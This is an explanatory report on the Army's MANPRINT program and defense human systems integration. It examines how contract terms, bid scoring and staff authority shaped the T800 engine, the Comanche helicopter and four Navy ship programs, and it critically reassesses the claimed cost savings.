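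A Defense Department regulation still required every program to analyze safety and health and to start a human systems integration strategy early. The Army's instructions for requirements documents also called for an entry on each MANPRINT domain. Officials had to document how the requirements mapped to the request for proposals (RFP), and a MANPRINT representative was a core member of the teams that developed concepts and requirements.

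These duties were arguably more useful than the old plan, because they applied while the Army was deciding what to ask for and led directly to a contract. A school could satisfy the 1986 rule with a largely blank plan, and Rozmeski and Hinton told writers not to worry about missing data at the start. The loss of the audit trail was more serious, because the old system had required a group that canceled an analysis to leave a written reason. Brandenburg recommended keeping a file of MANPRINT records instead, and the Army Research Laboratory was going to write procedures for tracking issues.

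A requirement's place in the document also affected how hard it was to ignore. MANPRINT requirements normally went into a paragraph on program support. If the authors thought one was essential, they could list it among the few key performance parameters. Missing one of these can lead officials to restructure or cancel a program. The 45-minute repair requirement would probably go in the support paragraph, unless somebody persuaded the authors that the radar was useless without it.

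Much therefore depended on persuasion. Sixteen years after the program began, Brandenburg told MANPRINT staff that they had to be able to "do and sell", and that attending formal meetings was not enough because many decisions were irrevocable by then. On smaller programs, the requirements document was often due too soon after the team had formed for a formal analysis. In those cases, Brandenburg saw no effective substitute for a generalist who worked on site and talked to the developers often.

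### From an Army program to human systems integration

The Army extended MANPRINT to information systems in 1991, and the Defense Department adopted the same approach for all the services under the name human systems integration (HSI). The October 1994 edition of Army Regulation 602-2, *Manpower and Personnel Integration (MANPRINT) in the System Acquisition Process*, already presented the program as a way to carry out department directives, and the 2001 edition described it as the Army's means of fulfilling its HSI responsibilities. Programs shared by several services used the name HSI, and later policy gave HSI more detailed rules.

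The U.S. Army's *Army Acquisition Procedures* (2018) replaced "Manpower and Personnel Integration," the Army's own name for the work, with "Human Systems Integration" throughout, and the Army retitled Regulation 602-2 to match in June 2022.

Booher counts spreading the approach around the world among the main work of the last 20 years of his career. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted it as Human Factors Integration, keeping MANPRINT's six original domains and adding one for social and organizational factors, such as how teams share work and information. The name can confuse American readers because "human factors" here covers all the domains, including staffing and training, while human factors engineering is only one domain in the American scheme.

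## Contract terms and bid scoring: the T800 engine and the Comanche helicopter

MANPRINT had much more force when the Army wrote it into a contract or counted it when scoring bids. The Army did both in the 1980s for a light helicopter meant to replace its Vietnam-era scout and attack aircraft. The program began as the Light Helicopter Experimental (LHX) and became the RAH-66 Comanche. Its engine, the T800, had a separate contract.

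The fullest account is Booher's *Human Factors Integration* (1997), a report for the Army Research Laboratory that also covers the Apache Longbow attack helicopter and the Fox, a vehicle that detects nuclear, biological and chemical contamination. As a former director of MANPRINT, Booher was well placed to know what the engineers had changed, but he also had a stake in the program's reputation. His stake casts more doubt on the savings he reports than on the design changes.

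### A limit on mechanics

Under the request for proposals for the T800, the new engine could not require more mechanics or more highly skilled ones. Normally, an engineer could add a complicated part and leave the Army to find or train someone to maintain it. Under this rule, an engineer who made one part harder to maintain had to make another easier.

Allison and Garrett, two engine companies that had formed a partnership in 1984, won the T800 contract. According to Booher, the T800 was the first Army development program in which MANPRINT played a major role. Many of the changes were small, and a mechanic would notice most of them.

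| Change to the engine | Effect on maintenance |
|---|---|
| Separate modules | The engine needs no scheduled overhaul |
| A different pin arrangement on each of 19 electrical connectors | A mechanic cannot plug a cable into the wrong socket |
| Reusable pipe fittings, with no gaskets or O-rings | Mechanics have fewer small parts to replace |
| Fuel and oil pipes placed where nobody can use them as handholds | Mechanics are less likely to bend a pipe while climbing |
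| Oil gauge visible from above | Mechanics can check the oil without removing anything |
| No adjustment or calibration after repairs in the field | The engine goes back into service sooner |

The engineers also eliminated the need for a torque wrench, which tightens a bolt to an exact force. According to the U.S. Army's *The MANPRINT Program*, a promotional page from the MANPRINT office, mechanics in the field needed only six common hand tools. Booher reports that making the engine easier to maintain also made it more reliable.

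The size of the benefit is harder to establish because Booher gives the 40 percent figure for two different quantities. In one place he says the engine reduced the training burden by as much as 40 percent compared with similar engines, and in another he says it reduced maintenance hours by 40 percent.

A limit of this kind is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but it gives a bidder no reason to do better. For the helicopter itself, the Army also offered bidders points.

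### Points in the competition

In late 1988 the Army hired two teams, Boeing with Sikorsky and Bell with McDonnell Douglas, to design competing helicopters. Booher says earlier competitions had placed the MANPRINT domains under other headings. This time the Army scored them as a separate area and told industry so in the request for proposals.

| Area of the bid | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Technical merit | 35 percent |
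| MANPRINT and training | 17.5 percent |
| Reliability, maintainability and logistics support | 17.5 percent |
| Production | 10 percent |
| Everything else | 20 percent |

One review team handled both MANPRINT and logistics, which together counted for 35 percent, the same as technical merit.

A subject scored only as part of a larger category could count for very little. The technical score made up 35 percent of the whole bid, the air vehicle made up 40 percent of the technical score, and crew stations made up 6 percent of the air vehicle. The design of the cockpit as a place to work was therefore worth 0.84 percent of the bid, and a bidder could have done very badly on it with little effect on its total score. The comparison with 17.5 percent is not exact, because MANPRINT covers far more than crew stations.

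If officials scored each area out of 100 and added the weighted results, a team that led by 10 points on technical merit would gain 3.5 points overall. Its rival could cancel that lead by scoring 20 points higher on MANPRINT. If MANPRINT had carried a weight of 2 percent, the rival would have recovered only 2 of those 3.5 points, even if it scored 100 on MANPRINT and the leading team scored zero.

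The Army also built human factors into the technical criteria and marked many of them as having strong or moderate MANPRINT implications. Booher thinks this influenced the design even more than the separate heading did, once that heading had convinced industry that the government was serious. Contractors then had to commit to MANPRINT goals in the contract, and the statement of work required them to look for ways to apply human factors principles to the helicopter's operation, support and maintenance.

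The Army chose Boeing and Sikorsky in early 1991. According to GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992), the Army said it emphasized supportability in picking the winner, including how easily soldiers could maintain the aircraft in the field. Booher does not give the teams' scores, so it is unclear whether MANPRINT changed the result. But the scoring weights could still affect both designs, because both teams knew the weights while designing the aircraft.

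### How a workload model added a seat

The Army originally wanted a combat version with a single pilot, who would fly close to the ground, look for targets, talk to other units and fire weapons. Before it had a cockpit to test, the Army had to determine whether one person could do all this.

The LHX program office asked for research support, and a contractor, Anacapa Sciences, helped develop a computer model of crew workload. Aldrich and Szabo explain the method in *Predicting Operator Workload During System Design*. Analysts divided each mission into segments, each segment into functions, and each function into tasks. They estimated how long each task would take and rated its demands from 1 to 7. The LHX version had separate ratings for seeing, hearing, thinking and moving the controls.

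The model then put the tasks on a timeline and, for every half second, added the ratings of tasks that one person had to do at once. A total of 8 for any kind of demand counted as an overload. No single task could reach 8, so every overload came from a combination of tasks.

For example, suppose analysts rate the visual demand of watching the terrain at 5 and of reading a map at 4. A pilot doing both has a visual total of 9, which is an overload. If a second crew member reads the map, the pilot's total is 5 and the second crew member's is 4. If the Army puts the helicopter's position on a display inside the pilot's helmet, reading the display might rate only 2, and a single pilot's total would fall to 7.

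Booher reports how many overloads the model predicted for the LHX missions. An earlier Army analysis in *Light Helicopter Family Trade-Off Analysis* (Hickman, Armstrong and Clesk, 1985) counted how many of 29 mission segments contained an overload.

| Design | Overloads (Booher) | Segments with an overload, out of 29 (Hickman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot, no automation | 263 | 29 |
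| Two crew, no automation | 43 | 15 |
| One pilot, with automation | 10 | 2 |
| Two crew, with automation | 0 | 0 |

Automation removed 96 percent of a single pilot's overloads, while adding a second person removed 84 percent, so automation was the better choice if the Army could have only one. But the ten remaining overloads fell at critical moments, and Hickman and colleagues found that one of the two overloaded segments was reconnaissance, a main purpose of the aircraft. They also noticed that the Army's draft requirements left out some of the automation the model had assumed. A real single-pilot helicopter would probably have been worse than the table suggests.

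The exact numbers are less certain than the general pattern. Aldrich and Szabo state that the predictions "have not been validated". Researchers still had to check the ratings, the task times and the threshold of 8. With a slightly higher threshold, some or all of the single pilot's ten overloads might have disappeared.

Hickman and colleagues, however, put pilots in a simulator with a virtual cockpit and found that enemy weapons repeatedly destroyed the helicopter while its only pilot was guiding a missile. Several times a weapon did not fire when the pilot gave a voice command, which immediately added to the pilot's stress. Navy records showed a lifetime mishap rate of 1.52 for the two-seat A-6 attack aircraft and 2.66 for the single-seat A-7, although these aircraft flew different missions. Hickman and colleagues recommended a two-person crew until simulations showed that one person was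 enough.

The Army adopted a two-seat design. GAO dates the decision to 1987 and also attributes it to research showing that the workload was too great for one person. The second seat is the best-supported case of human factors influence on the Comanche because the evidence for it does not depend on MANPRINT's supporters.

A manpower analysis found that the two-seat version would need 12 percent more maintenance support because of the extra cockpit equipment, and the Army would need more aircrew. The domains conflicted, and in this case the Army put mission performance ahead of staffing. It still expected a net manpower saving elsewhere, because another model predicted that the requirement in a light infantry division would fall from 416 to 313 with the new helicopter.

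It is less clear how much credit the MANPRINT mandate deserves. Hickman and colleagues finished their analysis in May 1985, before the Army had set up the MANPRINT directorate. The program office wanted an answer about workload and received one early enough to use.

### Soldiers at the factory and a new rotor blade

Before choosing a winner, the Army sent the competing contractors pilots and mechanics whom it had selected for their experience and their ability to explain what users needed. After the choice, it placed a team of soldiers at the winner's site as an extension of the office that represented users, separate from both the program manager's office and the government office at the plant. Booher estimates that a typical program would have reached peak user involvement about three and a half years later.

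The main advantage was speed, because an engineer could ask a mechanic about a drawing the same day instead of waiting for a formal review. In one case, the contractor and the government approved a change to the rotor in 30 days rather than the 12 months the usual process would have taken.

*Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology* (Garamone, 1998), an article from the Pentagon's news service, quotes a member of the Army team on the value of a sergeant with 16 years of experience who had changed electronic units in the field with a flashlight in his mouth. Someone with that experience can spot an awkward access panel at once, but cannot stand in for ordinary mechanics in a test.

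Boeing and Sikorsky's design for the Comanche's main rotor blade met the government's specification, but the team's own MANPRINT and logistics staff thought the blade would be hard to maintain and transport. The team was still competing for the contract and did not want to put design effort into something the Army had not required. The specialists kept arguing, and the team eventually developed a modular blade that was easier to maintain and harder to install incorrectly.

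The analysis, testing and new drawings took 395 hours of work, which probably cost the contractor less than $50,000. A later analysis projected savings of about $150 million over the life of the fleet, mostly because the Army would need fewer and less skilled people to maintain the blades. The projected savings are at least 3,000 times the cost of the design work, and would still be 30 times the cost if the projection were a hundred times too high. Booher does not say whether the new blade cost more to manufacture.

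Competition made the team reluctant to pay for an improvement the specification did not require. But the bid scoring gave the specialists a commercial argument for it, because an easier blade could earn points under both MANPRINT and logistics. The contractor could therefore benefit from savings that would otherwise have appeared only in the Army's future support budget.

### The claimed returns

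Booher's summary gives three ratios of savings to investment. The arithmetic is mostly sound, but each ratio depends a good deal on what is counted.

| System | Claimed savings | Investment | Booher's ratio | Recomputed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche | $3.29 billion over 20 years | $74.9 million | 43.9 to 1 | 43.9 to 1, or 122 to 1 with $26.9 million as the investment |
| Apache Longbow | $268.8 million over 20 years | $12.3 million | 21.8 to 1 | 21.9 to 1, or 5.1 to 1 with only the savings that analysts calculated |
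| Fox | $2 million to $4 million within a year | $60,000 | 33.0 to 1 | 33 to 1 at the low end, 67 to 1 at the high end |

Booher also uses the higher Comanche ratio in his text. It counts only the MANPRINT spending the Army planned for fiscal years 1997 to 2006 and leaves out earlier design work. The lower ratio appears to include that work, so it is more reasonable.

The $3.29 billion figure for the Comanche came from a 1995 study by Minninger, Skonieczny and Yawn, which drew on five years of records from the contractor and the program office. The total is made up of $2.67 billion for manpower, $440 million for personnel and training, and $180 million for safety, health and survivability. The study compared the Comanche with the two older helicopters it would replace, the OH-58 Kiowa and the AH-1 Cobra, with all three flying at the same rate.

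A new helicopter might need fewer mechanics than a Vietnam-era one even without MANPRINT, because digital electronics and composite materials had also improved. A better comparison would be with a Comanche the same companies designed without MANPRINT, but no such aircraft existed. Booher acknowledges that the analysts could not always separate MANPRINT's contribution from the contribution of reliability and logistics work.

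He also says the Army would have spent nearly as much on the MANPRINT domains if it had funded each one separately, as before. If so, integrating them cost little extra. But separate specialists would presumably have achieved some of the savings too, so the ratio of total savings to total spending does not measure what integration added.

A second problem is that the analysts assumed the Comanche would meet the Army's maintenance requirement when they calculated the manpower figure, which makes up 81 percent of the total. They used that requirement as the Comanche's maintenance rate but took the rates for the older helicopters from an Army regulation.

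GAO gives reasons to doubt this. The Army required the Comanche to need only 2.6 hours of maintenance per flight hour. According to the Army Aviation Center, the Kiowa needed 3.49 hours, the Cobra 10.22 and the Apache about 15. In April 1990, a cost analysis group in the Office of the Secretary of Defense independently estimated that the Comanche would need 9.0 hours.

At the planned wartime rate of 2,200 flying hours a year, each helicopter would need 5,720 hours of maintenance a year by the Army's figure and 19,800 by the independent estimate. At 9.0 maintenance hours per flight hour, the independent estimate, the Comanche would need 12 percent less maintenance than the Cobra but more than two and a half times as much as the Kiowa. Much of the projected manpower saving could disappear or become an added cost.

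The independent estimate was crude as well. The group worked out how maintenance hours rose with the weight of a helicopter's electronics, then subtracted 30 percent for better technology. This method did not directly count MANPRINT's changes, such as access panels and simpler connectors. The Army's measure had a related fault. It counted only time spent working on the aircraft and left out time spent fetching tools and consulting manuals, some of which a smaller tool kit and a portable electronic manual might have saved. GAO recommended counting all maintenance time and later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

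The 2.6-hour figure also depended on the helicopter diagnosing its own faults. The specification called for the system to automatically detect 95 percent of electronic failures and correctly locate 98 percent of those, or about 93 percent of all electronic failures. An Army study in 1990 found that earlier built-in test systems had saved less maintenance labor than their designers predicted.

The Army had more broadly promised Congress that the helicopter would cost less than half as much to operate and support as the existing fleet. It then added the second pilot, which raised personnel costs, and by 1988 it had reduced the expected saving to 20 percent. In February 1992 it still had no documentation to support even that figure. A second audit in 1995, GAO's *Comanche Helicopter*, called the goal of lower operating and support costs "questionable" but found that the program was meeting its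 goal of reducing maintenance levels.

The price of each Comanche had tripled in ten years, which GAO attributed to program restructuring and a 74 percent cut in the number the Army planned to buy. GAO (2001) found that the estimated cost of development and production had risen by almost another $4.8 billion since 1999.

The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before any operational unit had received one, and none of the projected $3.29 billion in savings materialized. The cancellation does not show that the human factors work was bad, since a helicopter can be easy to maintain and still cost too much or lose its purpose. GAO had pointed out in 1992 that the Soviet threat the Comanche was meant to counter was gone.

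But a program manager deciding whether to invest in human factors does not know whether the weapon will be cancelled, and a fair estimate would account for that risk. If the Comanche had had an even chance of reaching service, its expected return would have been about 22 to 1 instead of 44 to 1. That is still very high, so the doubts about the baseline and the maintenance rate weaken the original claim more than the risk of cancellation does.

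Booher also says the Comanche would avoid 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries over 20 years. Analysts reviewed nine years of accidents in the older helicopters and found 65 deaths that better design could have prevented. That is about 7.2 deaths a year, compared with 4.6 in the projection, so the analysts did not simply extend the old rate.

Their list of improvements is very broad, however, and includes a stronger composite airframe, engines that could run for 20 minutes after losing their oil, and better night vision. A new helicopter would probably have had better night vision anyway. Human factors specialists contributed more directly to other improvements, such as the work platforms built into the airframe and the shroud that kept ground crews away from the tail rotor. The shroud added unplanned weight, so the designers had to save weight elsewhere to keep it. Because the Comanche never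 entered service, it did not save any of the 91 lives.

The savings estimate for the Apache Longbow helicopter began with a 1994 study by its contractor, McDonnell Douglas. The company's MANPRINT team had recorded 161 problems that it could not readily resolve with the designers. By the time of the study, the team had resolved 86 of them, and 80 of those were suitable for calculating savings. The analysts chose five of the 80.

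| Problem | Cost of the correction | Projected savings |
|---|---|---|
| A fairing could direct loose objects into the engine | About $10,000 | More than $10 million |
| Mechanics used fragile equipment as steps to reach the rotor | $568,000 | $4.6 million |
| Brackets blocked seats designed to collapse safely in a crash | Less than $10,000 | $2.6 million |
| Mechanics had to remove two components to insert a pin | $8,000 | About $300,000 |
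| Fasteners faced inward, behind other equipment | About $4,000 | More than $76,000 |

The corrections cost about $600,000. Booher reports total savings of $16.8 million, though the separate figures add up to at least $17.5 million. The difference might be because the total already subtracts the cost of the corrections.

The larger flaw is that Booher extrapolated from five problems to all 80 by multiplying the $16.8 million in savings by 16, which gave $268.8 million. This works only if the five were typical. He writes that they represented a wide range of effects, but he labels them "high payoff" in one of his charts. More than half of the savings came from the fairing alone, so the calculation in effect assumes that the other 75 problems included 15 more hazards with savings that large.

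A more cautious calculation counts only the savings that somebody estimated. Those savings, $16.8 million from five corrections, are about 5.1 times the combined cost of the MANPRINT team ($2.7 million) and the corrections themselves ($600,000). If the other 75 corrections had cost as much on average as these five and saved nothing, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. The work would still have paid for itself, provided that the five estimates are right.

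Some of those estimates are fairly robust. The analysts expected mechanics to reach for the rotor head more than 92,000 times over the life of the fleet, and assumed that they would ruin an expensive part 1 time in 50. The new work platform would recover its cost if they ruined one only about 1 time in 400. The analysts also valued a mechanic's time at only $7 an hour, which probably understates the savings in labor.

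The Fox case is unusual because the program manager both paid for the work and received the benefit. The Army wanted to cut the vehicle's crew from four to three while giving the soldiers more to do, and it expected automation to handle the extra work. The vehicle failed its operational test, and testers called it "unsuitable and ineffective". The program did not have enough money left for both a redesign and another full test.

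Army Research Laboratory specialists used computer models of the human body to combine two rear crew stations into one that a small woman could see and reach. They then modeled the crew's tasks and predicted that the new layout would shorten a mission by 22 minutes, or 12 percent. These results allowed the program to plan a much shorter test. The analysis took four months and cost $60,000, and Booher estimates that it saved between $2 million and $4 million.

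The $60,000 covers only the analysis, so adding the cost of building and installing the new workstation would lower the ratio. The case also gives little support for starting early, since the specialists arrived after the vehicle had failed. They were useful at that point because the program was close to cancellation and the manager badly needed their help.

### Evidence from outside the program

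Independent estimates of HSI's costs and benefits are scarce. The Comanche and Longbow figures came largely from contractors and program offices, and a former director of MANPRINT collected them. GAO was independent, but it examined the whole helicopter and did not try to isolate the effect of human factors work.

Algarín's word-count study did not rely on claimed savings, but its main supporter was the Army's HSI office, and the study's statistical models had little predictive power. The model for schedule problems, for instance, identified only 5 of the 146 cases where a problem occurred.

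The evidence that MANPRINT changed designs is better than the evidence that it saved money. The claimed savings of $3.29 billion depend on a forecast, whereas an engineer can inspect a changed connector, seat bracket or rotor blade. Named changes are also more convincing than counts of them. Boeing and Sikorsky credited MANPRINT with 500 improvements to the Comanche, but they had an interest in reporting a high number. Booher says that human factors work made more than 160 critical improvements to the Longbow, but 161 was the number of problems recorded, and the team had resolved only 86 of them.

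The T800 is the clearest example of a contract term shaping a design, because the request for proposals limited mechanics and skills and the engine's features follow fairly directly from that limit. Giving MANPRINT more weight in the Comanche's bid scoring probably had a similar effect on a larger scale, but the Army also put goals in the contract and sent soldiers to the factory, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

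A contract also binds a company only while the government keeps its own commitments. The T800 contract guaranteed the engine's production and operating costs. In 1990 the Secretary of Defense decided to buy fewer helicopters and start later, which voided those guarantees. The Army then needed about 12 percent more power for a heavier Comanche, at a cost of roughly $200 million. A program official expected the Army to lose the favorable price per engine it had negotiated.

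## Authority and staff: who could make a program comply

A program office writes its own requests for proposals, so strong contract terms depend on someone who can make the office include them. GAO's 2003 report on Navy crew sizes is the best evidence on who could do this. The Navy was developing four ships under the same rules, but their programs treated HSI very differently.

GAO looked at what four ship programs had done to keep their crews small, because a crew costs so much over a ship's life. The DD(X) was a destroyer, and the T-AKE was a cargo ship to supply other ships at sea with food, ammunition and spare parts. The JCC(X) was a floating headquarters for commanders, and the LHA(R) was an amphibious assault ship for landing Marines.

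| Ship | HSI work early in development | Formal goal for a smaller crew | Expected crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD(X) destroyer | Extensive | Yes, as a key performance parameter | 125 to 175, against 365 on the older destroyer |
| T-AKE cargo ship | Partial | No | 172, against 182 to 215 on older ships with civilian crews |
| JCC(X) command ship | Very limited | No | Undecided when the Navy cancelled the program |
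| LHA(R) assault ship | Very little | No | No more than the older ship's 1,230 or so |

### One ship with a crew limit and three without

The Navy asked for a destroyer with a small crew from the start. In its 1993 statement of need for the ship, it called for enough automation to bring "significant manpower reductions". In 1997 it made a crew of 95 to 150 a key performance parameter, so missing it could get the program cancelled. The following year the Pentagon's acquisition chief told the program to show that it could meet the limit before construction began, and both competing design teams had to submit an HSI plan.

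Designers then had a reason to look for work they could remove. They proposed rooms without corners, which are quicker to clean, and deck coverings that need no upkeep. Computers would handle much of the navigation, and staff on shore would take over some of the paperwork. Program officials told GAO that an informal goal, or one set later, would not have been nearly as effective.

Those officials had an interest in praising their own approach, but the LHA(R) program offers some evidence for their view. In August 2002 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, said of the ship the LHA(R) would replace, "I don't want any more ships like that," and complained that old technology needed too many people. The program office still planned only to keep the crew no larger than the old ship's. The office may not have had time to respond before GAO finished its review the following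 April, but nothing in the program's formal requirements obliged it to respond.

The JCC(X) program also put off HSI until the next phase. Its planners compared designs for a headquarters staff of 500 to 1,500, although existing command ships carried 285 to 449. Nobody used HSI to work out how many staff the commander needed. Staff size affects the size of the crew that runs the ship. The Navy cancelled the JCC(X) before the HSI work began, partly because the estimated crew was unacceptably large.

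On the T-AKE, the manager's authority was too narrow. The program used HSI to improve cargo handling inside the ship, with item scanners and an automated inventory, but not to improve cargo transfer between ships, which was the ship's main job. The transfer equipment had to fit the rest of the fleet, so the program could not redesign it alone. A separate team, which the Navy set up in 2000, had to deal with that problem for all ships.

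The choice of who would sail the T-AKE reduced its crew more than the ship's design did, so a specialist who studied only the equipment would have missed most of the reasons for the smaller crew. Navy sailors had once operated the older cargo ships with crews of 435 and 508. The Military Sealift Command, which uses civilian mariners, ran them with fewer than half as many people. Its ships carried no weapons, and its mariners had usually spent longer in their jobs. The command also assigned 9 people to each cargo transfer station, while the Navy assigned 20.

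### Why managers could wait

GAO gave four explanations for the differences: managers had wide discretion, near-term budgets discouraged investment, the offices that promoted HSI could not require it, and Navy culture favored large crews.

Defense Department policy told managers to develop an HSI strategy "early" but did not define the word. The LHA(R) office thought the concept phase was too soon, while the Navy's HSI experts thought it was the right time. Both could claim to be following the policy. The more detailed Navy guides would have settled the argument, but managers were free to ignore them.

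As with the filter in the hypothetical radar vehicle, managers also had little incentive to spend their own budgets on savings that would mostly go to others. The LHA(R) program had received only $20 million for research and development through fiscal year 2002, and its officials said they couldn't afford new labor-saving technology. GAO calculated that cutting the crew of 1,245 by 25 percent would save nearly $1 billion over the life of one ship. However, the Navy paid sailors from central accounts, so neither the program nor the fleet would have gained much from the saving. Officials said this encouraged commanders to see sailors as a "free resource".

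Several offices reviewed programs' documents and gave advice on HSI, but none could make a program comply. In October 2002 the Navy created an HSI directorate within the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys its ships, to certify that new ships had the right crews. But the Navy had decided only who would check, not how the directorate would certify a ship, at what stage, or what would happen to a program that failed.

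The Navy's staffing habits were hard to change, even for a program that wanted to change them. A Navy ship kept about 11 people on bridge watch, while a commercial ship had one on watch and another on standby. The DD(X) program spent about 18 months getting approval to reduce the number of people required during flight operations from 48 to 15. A program manager who will leave in three or four years might reasonably decide not to seek such a change.

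These explanations came mostly from program managers and HSI experts, and four ships are too few to measure how much each factor mattered. The destroyer was also meant to test new technology, so it had advantages besides its crew limit. But the explanations are consistent with one another. A manager who had discretion over HSI, no money for it and nobody to answer to would probably have delayed it even without any cultural resistance.

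The Defense Department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations. The Navy created SEAPRINT, modeled on MANPRINT, and required an HSI plan before a program's earliest milestone. The Navy also gave the new directorate authority to certify in writing that programs had done effective HSI work. GAO eventually marked all five as implemented.

One of the new rules was weaker than GAO's recommendation. GAO had wanted every new ship to have a crew-size goal as a key performance parameter. The Navy instructed program sponsors that they "should assume a default consideration" for one, so they could consider it and decline. The Navy did set such parameters for the littoral combat ship and for a planned group of supply ships. GAO's "implemented" label therefore reflects a change in Navy policy and is little evidence of whether later crews were the right size.

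### Less work or just fewer sailors?

The crew limit on the DD(X) was both a human requirement and a way to save money. GAO estimated that a crew of 150 instead of 365 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, or roughly $80,000 a year for each sailor cut. It put the total savings for the 32 ships then planned at more than $18 billion.

In November 2001, before the design was finished, the Navy restructured the program and relaxed the crew target for the first group of ships to between 125 and 175 sailors. The ship depended on immature technology for jobs such as controlling damage and running its computers. At $80,000 per sailor per year, increasing the crew from 150 to 175 gives up about $70 million of the $600 million saved on each ship. That seems a fair price for having 25 more people to fight a fire if the automation fails.

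The DD(X) became the Zumwalt class, with a crew of 147 and an air detachment of 28. If the detachment counts toward the limit, the total is exactly the relaxed maximum of 175. If it doesn't, the ship meets the original limit of 150. Either way, the crew is less than half the size of the older destroyer's, so the finished ship still reflects the requirement. The Navy lost most of the projected savings because it built only 3 of the 32 planned ships. Under GAO's assumptions, three ships with crews of 175 would save about $1.6 billion.

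HSI had already reduced crews on British and Dutch frigates by 30 to 40 percent, according to GAO. A smaller crew can be good for sailors too if designers have removed dull or dangerous work, but it is bad for them if fewer people have to do the same work. A program can meet a limit on crew size either way.

Meanwhile, the Navy was cutting crews on its existing ships through an effort it called "optimal manning," which began in October 2001. After pilot tests on one cruiser and one destroyer, it reduced the estimated workload at sea for both types of ship in March 2004. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) found that the official requirement for enlisted sailors on these ships fell by about 20 percent between 2001 and 2009, while actual crews fell by about 16 percent.

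Part of the reduction came from changing the formula. Navy analysts estimate the hours of work on a ship, and a computer model converts those hours into the number of people needed. In February 2002, the Navy raised one of the model's inputs, the standard workweek, from 67 to 70 hours. It also cut the allowances that the model added for tasks such as getting tools out and putting them away.

For example, suppose a ship has 20,100 hours of work a week. It needs 300 sailors if each works 67 hours, but about 287 for the same work if each works 70. The Navy raised its standard from 67 to 70 hours without the analysis that its own guidance called for. The standard was used for planning and did not limit how long a captain could make people work. The Navy said it was not meant to reflect the limits of endurance.

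The analysts also counted only work at sea, on the old assumption that ships are busier there than in port. GAO found that the Navy had never tested this assumption. Sailors said work in port was growing because they had to guard their ships more closely against terrorism. The Navy had also left its shore repair organizations less able to help crews with maintenance.

Lowering a ship's staffing requirement can make the ship look better staffed. Suppose a ship requires 300 enlisted sailors and has 270, or 90 percent. If the requirement falls by 20 percent and the crew by 16 percent, the ship requires 240 and has about 227, or nearly 95 percent. The crew has lost about 43 sailors, but an official who watched only the percentage would see an improvement.

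The Navy changed its training at the same time, replacing a six-month course for junior officers with computer-based lessons in 2003. Officials said this saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the 11 ships GAO visited said people trained by the new methods needed more teaching on board, and smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. HSI is meant to catch this kind of problem, in which two domains each save money by relying on the other.

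The Navy studied tasks and working methods during the pilot tests, so optimal manning was not based on accounting alone. Other changes, including sending some sailors to support the Army and Marine Corps, also make it hard to blame smaller crews for everything that went wrong. The Defense Department agreed in 2010 that the Navy should check its assumptions and standards. The Navy ended optimal manning in the early 2010s and began returning sailors to its surface ships.

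The crew-size requirement on the DD(X) could plausibly serve both sailors and the budget, because designers had years to remove the work. On the older cruisers and destroyers, the budget seems to have come first, since the Navy reduced the required crew partly by assuming longer hours. A crew limit protects sailors only if workload is also limited and the people who benefit from a smaller crew can't change the workload standard on their own.

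### The mandate in law and policy

By 2008 the duty to manage HSI had a basis in statute. To carry out that duty, the Department of Defense (2011) planned to establish "formal responsibility, authority, and accountability" for HSI. It divided the responsibility among three offices. The systems engineering office managed HSI on acquisition programs, a research office handled the related science, and the personnel office was responsible for policy and guidance. A joint committee coordinated them with the armed services. Because responsibility was divided, a manager with a dispute might still have been unsure which office to call.

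Congress restated the duty in a 2019 law, Public Law 116-92. Under that law, the Secretary of Defense, acting through the Under Secretary for acquisition and sustainment, "shall coordinate and manage" HSI activities throughout the department's acquisition programs (quoted in Gaither, 2024, *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Capabilities-Based Assessment and Acquisition Workforce Resources*, a conference briefing by an Army official). The wording makes one senior official responsible but sets no deadline for any particular program. The detail comes from the department's own rules.

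| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Directive 5000.01 (September 2020) | HSI planning begins "in the early stages" of a program |
| Instruction 5000.88 (November 2020) | The lead systems engineer makes sure that the program identifies and manages HSI risks |
| Instruction 5000.95 (April 2022) | The program carries out HSI from the first user requirements until disposal |

The directive repeats the vague word "early", which had let the LHA(R) program wait. Instruction 5000.95 is more precise because it starts the duty with the first user requirements. It is 16 pages long and replaced a two-page enclosure. According to Gaither, a program's HSI work must include a management plan, analyses of tasks and human error, and tests with users. Senior officials in the services and the Secretary's office oversee and approve the plans, and HSI experts must take part in the groups that write and review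 program documents.

The specialists' position inside a program is weaker. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020), the lead systems engineer handles HSI risks while "working for the PM", the program manager. The engineer can warn the manager that a crew station is badly designed, but the manager decides whether to pay for a new one. The instruction also requires programs to cover specialty engineering, which includes HSI, in their systems engineering plans, unless the official who approves the plan waives the requirement.

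Contracts give program offices similar discretion. SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out what contractors should do on defense programs. Each "shall" statement is numbered, so a program office can easily choose the ones it wants. This flexibility is sensible because a small radio does not need the same analysis as a destroyer, but it also lets the office quietly leave out the expensive parts.

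Reforms in 2025 and 2026 have made the legal position less certain. On November 7, 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new acquisition strategy and three memoranda, which Defense Acquisition Magazine's *Acquisition News and Highlights* (2026) describes as directing sweeping reforms. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* partly aims to make it easier for new companies to build military equipment. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the act moves major systems to a portfolio-based model, in which the department manages related programs together and includes long-term product support.

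A portfolio manager who is also responsible for support might have more reason to pay for a filter that mechanics can reach. But Section 811 of the act also repealed dozens of provisions from earlier authorization acts, according to the defense policy publication War on the Rocks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* had already identified the extent of the proposed repeals as an issue for Congress. The HSI duty came from earlier authorization acts, so it could be among the repealed provisions listed in Section 811, which anyone relying on the duty would need to check.

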